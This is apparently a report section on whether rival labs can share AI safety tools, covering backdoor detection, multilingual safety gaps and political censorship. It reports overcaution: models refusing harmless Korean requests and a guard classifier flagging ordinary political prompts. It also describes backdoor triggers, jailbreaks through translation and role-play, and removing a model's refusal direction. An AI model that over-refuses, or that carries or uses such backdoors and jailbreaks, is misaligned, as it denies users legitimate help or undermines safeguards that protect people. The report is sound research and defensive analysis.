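*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some networks with many layers. The honest and altered versions of these networks are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, which could help to disguise a forbidden image as a permitted one. The theorem applies only if the network's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Guard classifiers built from ordinary language models do not meet these conditions, so the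 theorem does not apply to them, though this does not show that they are safe.

A more encouraging result is that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot plant a working backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn from the same kind of data (Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). The attacker has a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 if input x should set off the bad behaviour and 0 otherwise, and trains a model on m examples labelled according to V. If the backdoor works, anyone can estimate V(x) by checking whether the model misbehaves on x, so the training must have learned V from those examples. A defender with m examples of the same kind could therefore run the same training and get a copy of the rule that is wrong no more often than the backdoor itself. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the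 theory.

This result is of limited help to a recipient, which would need examples that trigger the backdoor and usually has none until something goes wrong. A rival that trained the model could also have used methods the theorem doesn't cover, such as writing a backdoor directly into the weights. The result is more reassuring about poisoned text on the internet than about a hostile developer.

### What current detectors find

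Microsoft's scanner looks for three signs of a backdoor. A trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the internal mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt affect the next word. Backdoored models also tend to leak fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Finally, the backdoor often activates when only part of the trigger is present. The scanner extracts possible triggers from leaked text and ranks them, and it doesn't need to know in advance what the backdoor does.

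*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The detection rate is good, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20 percent. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It has more trouble with varied responses such as insecure code, which would be more useful to a saboteur.

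Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the weights and a general idea of the behaviour to look for, but no clean copy of the model and none of its training data. Three automated searches that adjusted a prompt step by step found jailbreaks but never the planted backdoor trigger. Testing candidate triggers one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A recipient could test every token in a model's vocabulary to look for a one-token trigger, but for two-token triggers, a list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million ordered pairs, and the researchers tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. Some of their backdoors responded to a subject or a style of writing rather than a fixed phrase.

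Many of the backdoored models were also unusually easy to jailbreak, which Hughes and colleagues consider a useful warning sign. It would be a weak sign for Chinese open-weight models, because poor safeguards already make several of them easy to jailbreak.

Comparing two models can reveal hidden behaviour without anyone having to guess what it is. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model they assumed to be clean to match a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The two models then behaved alike on most subjects but differed near the trigger for the hidden behaviour, which the training had not covered. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups came first. On the main measure, the rankings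 for backdoored models scored between 0.40, for a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

The clean model can come from a different family, so a suspicious laboratory could try one it had trained itself. It would still need test prompts near the trigger, which Haselhorst and colleagues made sure to include in their collection. The method also detected political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scoring 0.54 against 0.16 for a random order. A difference between two models therefore shows that one treats a subject unusually, but someone still has to work out why.

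Other tools monitor a model while people use it. *SpecGuard* (2026) builds on a common way to speed up language models, in which a small draft model suggests the next tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the main model accepts fewer suggestions. An attacker who trained the backdoor to avoid this signal could hide it well only by making it much less effective. But detection during use may come too late if the first triggered answer deletes a database.

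Auditors also have to use their tools well. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and an AI investigator that tries to identify each model's behaviour. The investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model, rather than tools for examining the model's internals. A tool that pointed to the right behaviour did not always help, because the investigator sometimes used it poorly.

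### Suspicions in both directions

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had agreed only weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. It demanded an explanation and documents but published no test in which anyone tracked or disabled an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

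The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the United States that May, would indeed have required exported AI chips to verify their location. Chinese officials may have treated a proposal for future chips as evidence about existing ones, or mistaken ordinary data-centre management software for a means of remote control. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a reason to encourage doubts about Nvidia. None of this proves that the H20 had no backdoor, and a buyer cannot easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors. But the public case against the chip rested on what American politicians wanted, and the same argument would apply to any American safety tool.

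Americans who suspected sabotage could point to an experiment. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the US security company ran DeepSeek-R1 from its weights and gave it 50 programming tasks. The company added irrelevant details about the customer to some prompts and had another model judge the code. Without such details, R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 percent of cases. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

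The press often reported this as an increase of up to 50 percent. For the Tibet prompt, the increase was about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details and collected 250 answers for each, so the Tibet prompt produced about 20 more vulnerable programs than expected (68 instead of about 48). With so many combinations, a single gap of that size could be chance, but a pattern across several sensitive subjects is less likely to be. The judge agreed with a human expert on whether code was vulnerable in 91 percent of 85 sampled answers. That is reasonable accuracy, but its mistakes could matter when the differences are this small.

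CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, although VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules. CrowdStrike suggested that training on politically acceptable answers had taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. This could have made its work for those groups worse in general, much as training on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave in other areas. The effect would also be hard to use for sabotage, since an attacker could not predict which programs would have a flaw or where. It is still a defect for a Tibetan organisation that uses the code.

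CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer, and called this an "intrinsic kill switch". The refusals it observed were trained into the model's weights, although the term suggests remote control. A fairer test for sabotage would include subjects that are equally unfamiliar to the model but not politically sensitive in China, and check whether the flaws in its code were consistent enough to exploit.

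A model's nationality is a poor substitute for testing the model. Matsuoka doesn't treat national origin as evidence of a backdoor or as a category of technical risk, partly because anyone who later fine-tunes, compresses or repackages a model can add a backdoor. A government may still care who had the opportunity and motive to add one, but that is a reason to test a particular file more carefully.

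### What each precaution leaves uncovered

Publishing a tool's source code lets both sides read it, and a bounty pays outsiders who find faults. Bucknall and colleagues recommend both for systems that verify compliance with an agreement. But reviewers can miss things, and the program people download may not match the published code. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, after noticing that logins had slowed slightly. Part of the attack was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository. A careful recipient therefore builds the program from the source code it has reviewed. This precaution does not work for a model, because nobody can read billions of weights the way they read source code.

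A recipient can avoid using the sender's code by rebuilding a tool from its description. DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI and the RealSafe-R1 project both worked roughly this way. An engineer can also write a basic evaluation framework from a good description, and a laboratory with the labelled examples can train its own guard classifier from a written policy. Rebuilding does not remove flaws in the underlying idea. Rebuilding a whole model means pre-training a new one, which removes most of the reason to accept the sender's model.

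Retraining a model on one's own data is much cheaper, but it may weaken the safety training that made the model worth having and still leave a backdoor in place. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights. Retraining also cannot reliably remove hidden traits that a model picked up from a teacher model built on the same base model, because nobody knows which examples would correct them.

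Joint development lets each side watch the other work, but it also gives a partner's engineers the chance to insert something harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the trainer proves that it followed an agreed procedure and the two parties generate the random numbers together, so that neither can plant a backdoor by choosing them. The proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself, a serious obstacle for a large model. It also would not show whether the agreed data or procedure was sound, so a recipient that relied on the sender's expertise for those would still have to trust the sender.

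A third country could review a tool for both sides. Singapore, which has its own testing software, might be more acceptable to Beijing than Britain, whose security institute tests models jointly with the US government. The reviewer could keep its test questions secret and publish a digital fingerprint of the reviewed file so recipients could check that their copy matched. But the reviewer's detectors would miss the same backdoors as everyone else's, and it would have to review each new version.

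### Which gifts a recipient can check cheaply

Written principles, incident procedures and advice about failed training runs are the easiest to check for sabotage. They contain nothing to execute, and an engineer can usually test training advice on a small model first. Testing it at full scale is expensive, but a laboratory can increase the size of its runs gradually and stop if the benefit disappears.

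Evaluation software is fairly easy to check too. A recipient can read the code, run it on a computer with no network connection, and look at individual answers as well as the final score. It can also train a few small models with known faults, as *AuditBench* does, and see whether the test catches those faults. This won't reveal a gap that nobody on the recipient's side has thought of, so the foreign test should supplement the recipient's own tests, never replace them.

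A guard classifier is harder to check for sabotage but easy to use safely. If the recipient runs it alongside its own filter and blocks anything that either one flags, a blind spot in the foreign classifier will not let through anything the recipient's own filter would have stopped. The remaining drawback is extra false alarms, which the recipient can measure on ordinary requests. People can check the labels in a shared dataset and look for odd repeated phrases, but a sample will easily miss a few hundred poisoned examples.

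No quick check can show that a complete set of model weights is free of sabotage. A recipient can scan for known kinds of backdoor, but a clean result mainly rules out the kinds the scanner was built to find. The recipient can also limit the damage a backdoor could do by denying the model network access and passwords and by requiring a person to approve important actions. These limits are acceptable for a research model but would make a general-purpose agent much less useful. A program that can afford to train its own models is therefore usually better off adopting the rival's methods and tests but not its weights.

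## Why safety training in English weakens in other languages

A sound safety method, free of sabotage, can still protect a laboratory less than it protected the sender because the laboratory's users write in another language. Most safety training examples are in English, while a model learns other languages from the much larger pre-training text. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in Swahili well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse it.

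### How refusal falls behind ability

Researchers often sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. A language with more than 1 percent is high-resource, one with less than 0.1 percent is low-resource, and those in between are medium-resource. On this scale, Chinese and Russian are high-resource, Arabic is medium-resource, and Swahili and Yoruba are low-resource.

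Safety research is skewed towards English even more than the web is. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese. Even Chinese groups often work in English. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset of preferred and rejected answers, is in English, so *MPO* (2025) had to translate a sample of it to study other languages. *MPO* found that models favour safe answers over unsafe ones less strongly in languages with less training text.

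The way models divide text into tokens may add to the problem. Developers build the list of tokens from the most frequent pieces of text, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in a rarer language may break into many. The work on Llama 2 showed that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, such as "I cannot". A refusal in Amharic begins with different tokens, which training in English may hardly affect. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the languages with the most fragmented words also tend to have the least training text.

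Translating the English examples helps least in low-resource languages, where the need is greatest. *The Language Barrier* (2024) trained a model on translations of human ratings that Anthropic had published. This reduced harmful answers in high-resource languages but made little or no difference in low-resource ones. Translation can also change a prompt's meaning. In one Malay test, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent.

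Some harms are missing from English training examples because they are specific to other places. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) report in *ROK-FORTRESS* that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. Even a perfect translation of American training data would not have included the second route.

### From GPT-4 to the joint government tests

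Two papers brought the problem to wide attention in October 2023. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) came mainly from Alibaba's research arm, so a Chinese company was already studying this weakness in American models. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95 percent of the prompts in English, 3.6 percent in three high-resource languages including Chinese, and 10.2 percent in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. When the researchers added a jailbreak written in English, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 28 percent of the English prompts and an average of 41 percent of those in the other languages.

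In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 complied with 53 percent of the requests in Zulu. An attacker who could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have gotten it to comply with 79 percent.

The table compares those GPT-4 results with a later test of three small open-weight models, showing the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The later test, from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. The two papers graded answers differently, so comparisons between languages are more reliable than those between GPT-4 and the later models.

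| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.0% | 2.7% | Not tested | 3.7% | 53.1% (Zulu) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 11.9% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 82.9% (Yoruba) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 74.0% (Yoruba) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 56.6% (Yoruba) |

Alibaba's Qwen was less safe in Chinese than in English. A Chinese developer therefore cannot assume that its own language is the best protected.

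Governments ran a broader test, led by Singapore, through the international network of AI safety institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the test to February 2025 and reports finding no published joint exercise after July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking. People then checked whether each answer was acceptable.

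On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. Most results come from a single run and few annotators, so small differences between languages are not reliable.

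### Whether the gap has narrowed

For the strongest models, the difference between high- and low-resource languages has largely disappeared on the best-known test. Lee and colleagues, from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, repeated the test by Deng and colleagues on 13 newer models, most released in 2025. Across 81,900 answers, the models responded unsafely 24.5 percent of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2 percent of the time in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the next table, a positive gap means the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

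| Model | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 | −1.5 |

More than a fifth of all answers were unsafe, so a small gap does not make a model safe. The low-resource group also included only Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which together have hundreds of millions of speakers. *LSR* (2026) found that refusal rates fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages, so the improvement has not reached every language or every small model.

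A trend is harder to identify for Chinese, because the repeated test groups it with English and the overall figures would not reveal a gap between the two. GPT-4's gap for Chinese was already under 2 percentage points in 2023, while the three small models had gaps of 3 to 10 points. For Arabic, the gap was about 3 points on GPT-4 and 3 to 7 on the small models. The small models were at most 2.2 points worse in Russian than in English, but there is no earlier Russian result to show whether that is an improvement. For all three languages, the evidence better supports saying that the gap is usually small than that it is closing.

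The gap also depends on whether the tester uses a jailbreak or asks directly. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues used 1,235 tasks on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, with prompts translated into Korean by people. When the prompts contained jailbreaks, the 14 models' average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. When the researchers made the same requests directly, the five open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, complied 6 points more often in Korean, while the closed models from American companies still complied less often in Korean.

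One likely reason is that the testers had refined their jailbreaks on American models in English, and the jailbreaks became somewhat less effective when translated. A laboratory that tests its model only with translated jailbreaks could therefore overestimate the model's safety. Models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many, so part of the apparent safety came from a general tendency to refuse.

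### Missing a harm, and disagreeing about one

In the joint exercise, both models refused in English to explain how to run an advertising campaign that used a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson without permission. When the same request came in Telugu, a language of southern India, one of them gave step-by-step instructions, followed by a short section on ethics. This was a clear technical failure and not a policy choice, because the model had a rule against such requests and failed to apply it in Telugu.

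Another prompt in the same exercise concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The test treated help with copying it as a copyright violation, but the annotator was judging answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death. China also protects works for 50 years after the author's death, while Britain protects them for 70. Whether a model is right to reproduce the poem can therefore depend on the country, and more safety training would not change that.

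The two problems need different remedies. More examples or a better filter can correct a technical failure. A disagreement requires someone to choose which law or custom the model should follow, and the language of the prompt is a poor guide, because Cantonese speakers live in Hong Kong, Canada and many other places. (State-imposed political categories add a further difficulty, because the people affected may reject the rule themselves.)

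Some cases are hard to assign to either group. When asked about denying girls an education, one model strongly condemned the idea in English. In Farsi, it said that girls could benefit from education and only mildly disagreed with the user. Canadian evaluators had noticed that refusals in Farsi were often indirect, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem rude. But a polite answer can leave a harmful belief unchallenged. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing safety tests for missing cases like this, where a model goes along with a dangerous premise. It also warns that these tests can confuse unsafe behaviour with bad grammar.

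### A shared signal for refusal

English safety training does build something that other languages can use. Wang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it read harmful and harmless requests. They then subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, r, is the refusal direction. Adding it to the model's activity makes refusals more likely, and removing it makes them less likely. When the researchers removed a direction calculated from English prompts, the models complied with far more harmful requests in every language tested. Directions calculated from Chinese, German and Thai prompts also worked, and compliance usually rose to nearly 90 percent or higher. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel.

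Even with a shared direction, a model may not refuse a harmful request. Wang and colleagues found that the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, and considered this a main cause of the failures. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer a more hopeful explanation. They tested the same three small models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones.

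For each request, Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness score, s = h · v, where h is the model's internal activity and v is the direction scaled to a length of 1. In low-resource languages, the score still distinguished harmful from harmless requests well, even where the model usually complied. But harmful requests scored lower than in English. Suppose a model refuses above a score of 5, and harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless Yoruba requests average 0. The scores separate harmful from harmless Yoruba requests, but the model still answers most of the harmful ones because they fall below the threshold. A lower threshold for Yoruba would correct this.

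The explanation does not cover every failure. Models still failed to refuse some requests even after the researchers strengthened the signal, and in some languages the two kinds of request did overlap.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The most direct fix is to train the model on safety examples in the language concerned. Deng and colleagues had a model write its own examples in several languages and fine-tuned ChatGPT on them. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.2 to about 4 percent on plain prompts and from 80.9 to 60 percent with the jailbreak, but it also became somewhat less useful. With this method, nobody has to write the examples by hand, but a model that knows little about a country will not write examples of the harms specific to it.

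Native speakers can supply those, though it takes more organisation. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how, in late 2024, Singapore's media regulator and the organisation Humane Intelligence had people from across the region look for culturally specific failures. The exercise covered ten languages and nine countries, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), and produced data for new tests.

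Buying or downloading a "multilingual" dataset is a weaker substitute. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about 20 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of broad coverage often did not hold for individual languages.

A multilingual guard classifier does not require changing the main model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, 2026) built training data in 11 languages for such a classifier by translating prompts back and forth, producing 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from a model's internal activity and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts let through. Their best version for Gemma reached 93.3 percent on the prompts from Deng and colleagues and 90.2 percent on an Indonesian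 test. The version for Llama reached only 76.5 and 71.3 percent.

Even the better figure is too low for automatic blocking. If the error rate were the same for harmful and harmless requests, and one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 99 percent of the alarms would be false.

Aziz and colleagues also used their classifier to change the models' answers. It adds the shared direction when a request looks harmful and removes it when the request looks harmless. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points in low-resource languages. Two earlier methods reached 33.6 and 6.8 points with the same examples. General knowledge did not decline, and for Qwen and Gemma, even examples from high-resource languages alone improved results.

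Even with a difference of 54.5 points, the model still makes many mistakes, by answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The repair also runs alongside the model without changing its weights, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get it. Anyone with an open-weight model can also misuse the discovery behind the repair by calculating the direction from English prompts and using it to remove refusals in many languages at once.

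### What a recipient has to redo

Training procedures can be shared without translation. The mathematics of RLHF is the same in Arabic as in English, and Inspect can run Chinese questions as easily as English ones. *LSR* has an open Inspect implementation, so another laboratory could keep the code and substitute its own prompts. Google's account of accidentally penalising a model's written reasoning in a small training run is also useful whatever language the users speak.

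Data filtering has to be adapted to the local language. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed documents that contained terms from a list. An English list would miss the same information in a Chinese paper, so a Chinese developer would have to compile its own list and check that the filter caught Chinese documents. Written principles also need translating, and someone has to decide which of them depend on foreign law.

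The recipient also needs its own test prompts, written in the informal or mixed language that people use. Canadian evaluators translated their prompts into formal Farsi, although native speakers may well chat with a model in a substantially different, informal style. Local staff then have to set the threshold for each filter and check any model that grades the answers. In the joint exercise, the automated judge's labels differed from human labels 10.6 percent of the time in Mandarin, 15 percent in Telugu and 18.9 percent in Japanese. In Farsi, the judge often missed a refusal unless the refusal came at the start of the answer.

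Moonshot or Alibaba can easily find people to do this in Chinese. Neither they nor their American competitors can find people as easily for Hausa or Javanese, although Chinese and American open-weight models compete for users in countries where people speak such languages. Shared test prompts in these languages would help both sides and reveal little about how either trains its models. The joint exercise offers a precedent because it included Kenya and its datasets are public, but China did not take part.

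## Safety methods used for censorship and political control

A Chinese laboratory that adapts a safety method to its own language must also adapt it to Chinese law, which restricts political speech as well as instructions for crime. RLHF, constitutional AI and guard classifiers can help block either, because the developer decides what to restrict. Sharing these methods with China may therefore help its government censor. How much it helps depends on what Chinese companies can already do.

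### One method, two policies

Little of the method used to build Alibaba's guard classifier Qwen3Guard depends on which content the policy prohibits. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers defined what counted as unsafe and had language models write prompts around chosen keywords. They paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of similar wording so that the classifier would not learn to flag a phrase like "how to make". Several Qwen models then labelled the examples by vote, and the developers fine-tuned Qwen3 on more than 1.19 million of them.

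| Step | Policy on weapons | Policy on political speech |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | No instructions for making weapons | No criticism of national leaders |
| Choose keywords | "Bomb", "TNT", "C4" | Leaders' names, "protest", "resign" |
| Write a prompt to block | How to make a bomb | A flyer telling the president to resign |
| Write a similar prompt to allow | How to make a cake | A flyer inviting people to a concert |

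The weapons examples follow Alibaba's, and the political ones are hypothetical. The training is the same for either policy, and whoever writes the policy decides which label is correct. To make the main model itself refuse, a developer can train it on the same prompts, pairing each forbidden one with a refusal.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a new policy without retraining. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used it with a policy for spotting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to mislead a model. A censor could instead give it a list of banned subjects.

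Political rules are harder to enforce than rules about weapons, partly because political taboos change with the news, while a recipe for explosives stays dangerous. Censors also often want the model to give an approved answer instead of refusing, which takes more training.

### China's rules for generative AI services

Interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023 require generative AI in China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

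A national standards committee, TC260, supplied the technical details. In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), it told companies to assemble a keyword list, a bank of test questions and a bank of questions to refuse. The October 2023 draft listed 31 risks in five groups, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The successor, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, also lists 31 in five groups (State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

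| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health |
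| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

Most of the 31 risks would be familiar to an American company. The first group combines subversion with terrorism and pornography, so a good overall score does not show whether a company has become better at protecting against violence or at controlling dissent. The list does not specifically mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

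The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups, and monthly updates. It also requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two more banks test refusals, one with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and the other with at least 500 it should answer. In an assessment that draws 300 questions from each, the model should refuse at least 285 of the first kind (95 percent) and at most 15 of the second (5 percent). These refusal rates come from an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90 percent requirement is in the main text.

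The questions a model is expected to answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company cannot comply by refusing everything about Chinese politics. Its model has to discuss much of the subject without breaking the content rules, which requires a more precise tool than a list of banned words.

Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhejiang University helped draft the standard. CSET, the American research centre that translated it, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its companies compete so hard and update their models so often.

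### Qwen3Guard and DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts unsafe content into nine categories, one of which is "Politically Sensitive Topics". Alibaba defines this category narrowly, as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures in a way that could deceive the public or cause social harm. Read literally, the definition would cover a forged election result but not an insult to a president.

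In use, the classifier seems to flag more than that. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a competing filter for Taiwan, examined 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged. Eighteen concerned politics, and many were ordinary discussion of public figures. Qwen3Guard flagged 3.9 percent of all the harmless prompts, and would have flagged less than 0.6 percent without the political ones. The test used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which blocks cases that Alibaba labels "controversial". Operators can choose a looser mode that allows them.

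*SingGuard* (2026), a guard model that can adapt to different policies, has much more explicitly political categories. They include advocacy of overthrowing a political system, illegal protests, distorted accounts of sensitive historical events and "malicious caricature" of officials.

Huawei and Zhejiang University built the political rules into a model itself, starting from DeepSeek's open weights, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Their *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* outlines the training. The developers wrote examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign law and on "core values", each with safe reasoning as well as a safe answer. They fine-tuned R1 on this data, much as the RealSafe-R1 group had done with smaller models, and then used RLHF.

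Reuters reported Huawei's results in September 2025. The model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at resisting harms that included toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content, but the rate fell to 40 percent when a tester disguised the request, for instance as role-play. Huawei said the model's overall success rate was 83 percent, 8 to 15 percent better than the original R1 and a large Qwen model, and that it lost less than 1 percent of its performance.

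These figures come from Huawei, the developer, which did not report political content separately, so the gain over R1 could have come mostly from the other harms. The report also gives no rate of mistaken refusals, which the standard limits to 5 percent. The fall to 40 percent does suggest that jailbreaks that bypass safety training also bypass trained censorship.

### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

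Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked almost every model each question 100 times, in separate conversations. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

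| Model | Year | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user who didn't already know who Liu was might not spot the error. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models.

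Chinese developers train on text that the state has already censored, but this alone does not explain the gap between Chinese and American models well. If it did, questions in English should get much freer answers. Models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Weak technology does not explain the results well either, because that gap shrank sharply on the 30 least sensitive questions.

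ChatGLM's low refusal rate also hints that regulation played a part, since Pan and Xu used a version released before the interim measures took effect. But ChatGLM also came from a university, and four models are too few to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Counting refusals also misses bias in the answers that models do give. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that told sanitised from unsanitised text with 91 percent accuracy, and found evidence of such bias in every model it tested.

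### Political demands on models elsewhere

The US government also sets political conditions for AI, but only for the models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour, and cites an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions and specifications that shape a model's judgements.

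OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms. Agencies may ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political subjects, and about any changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

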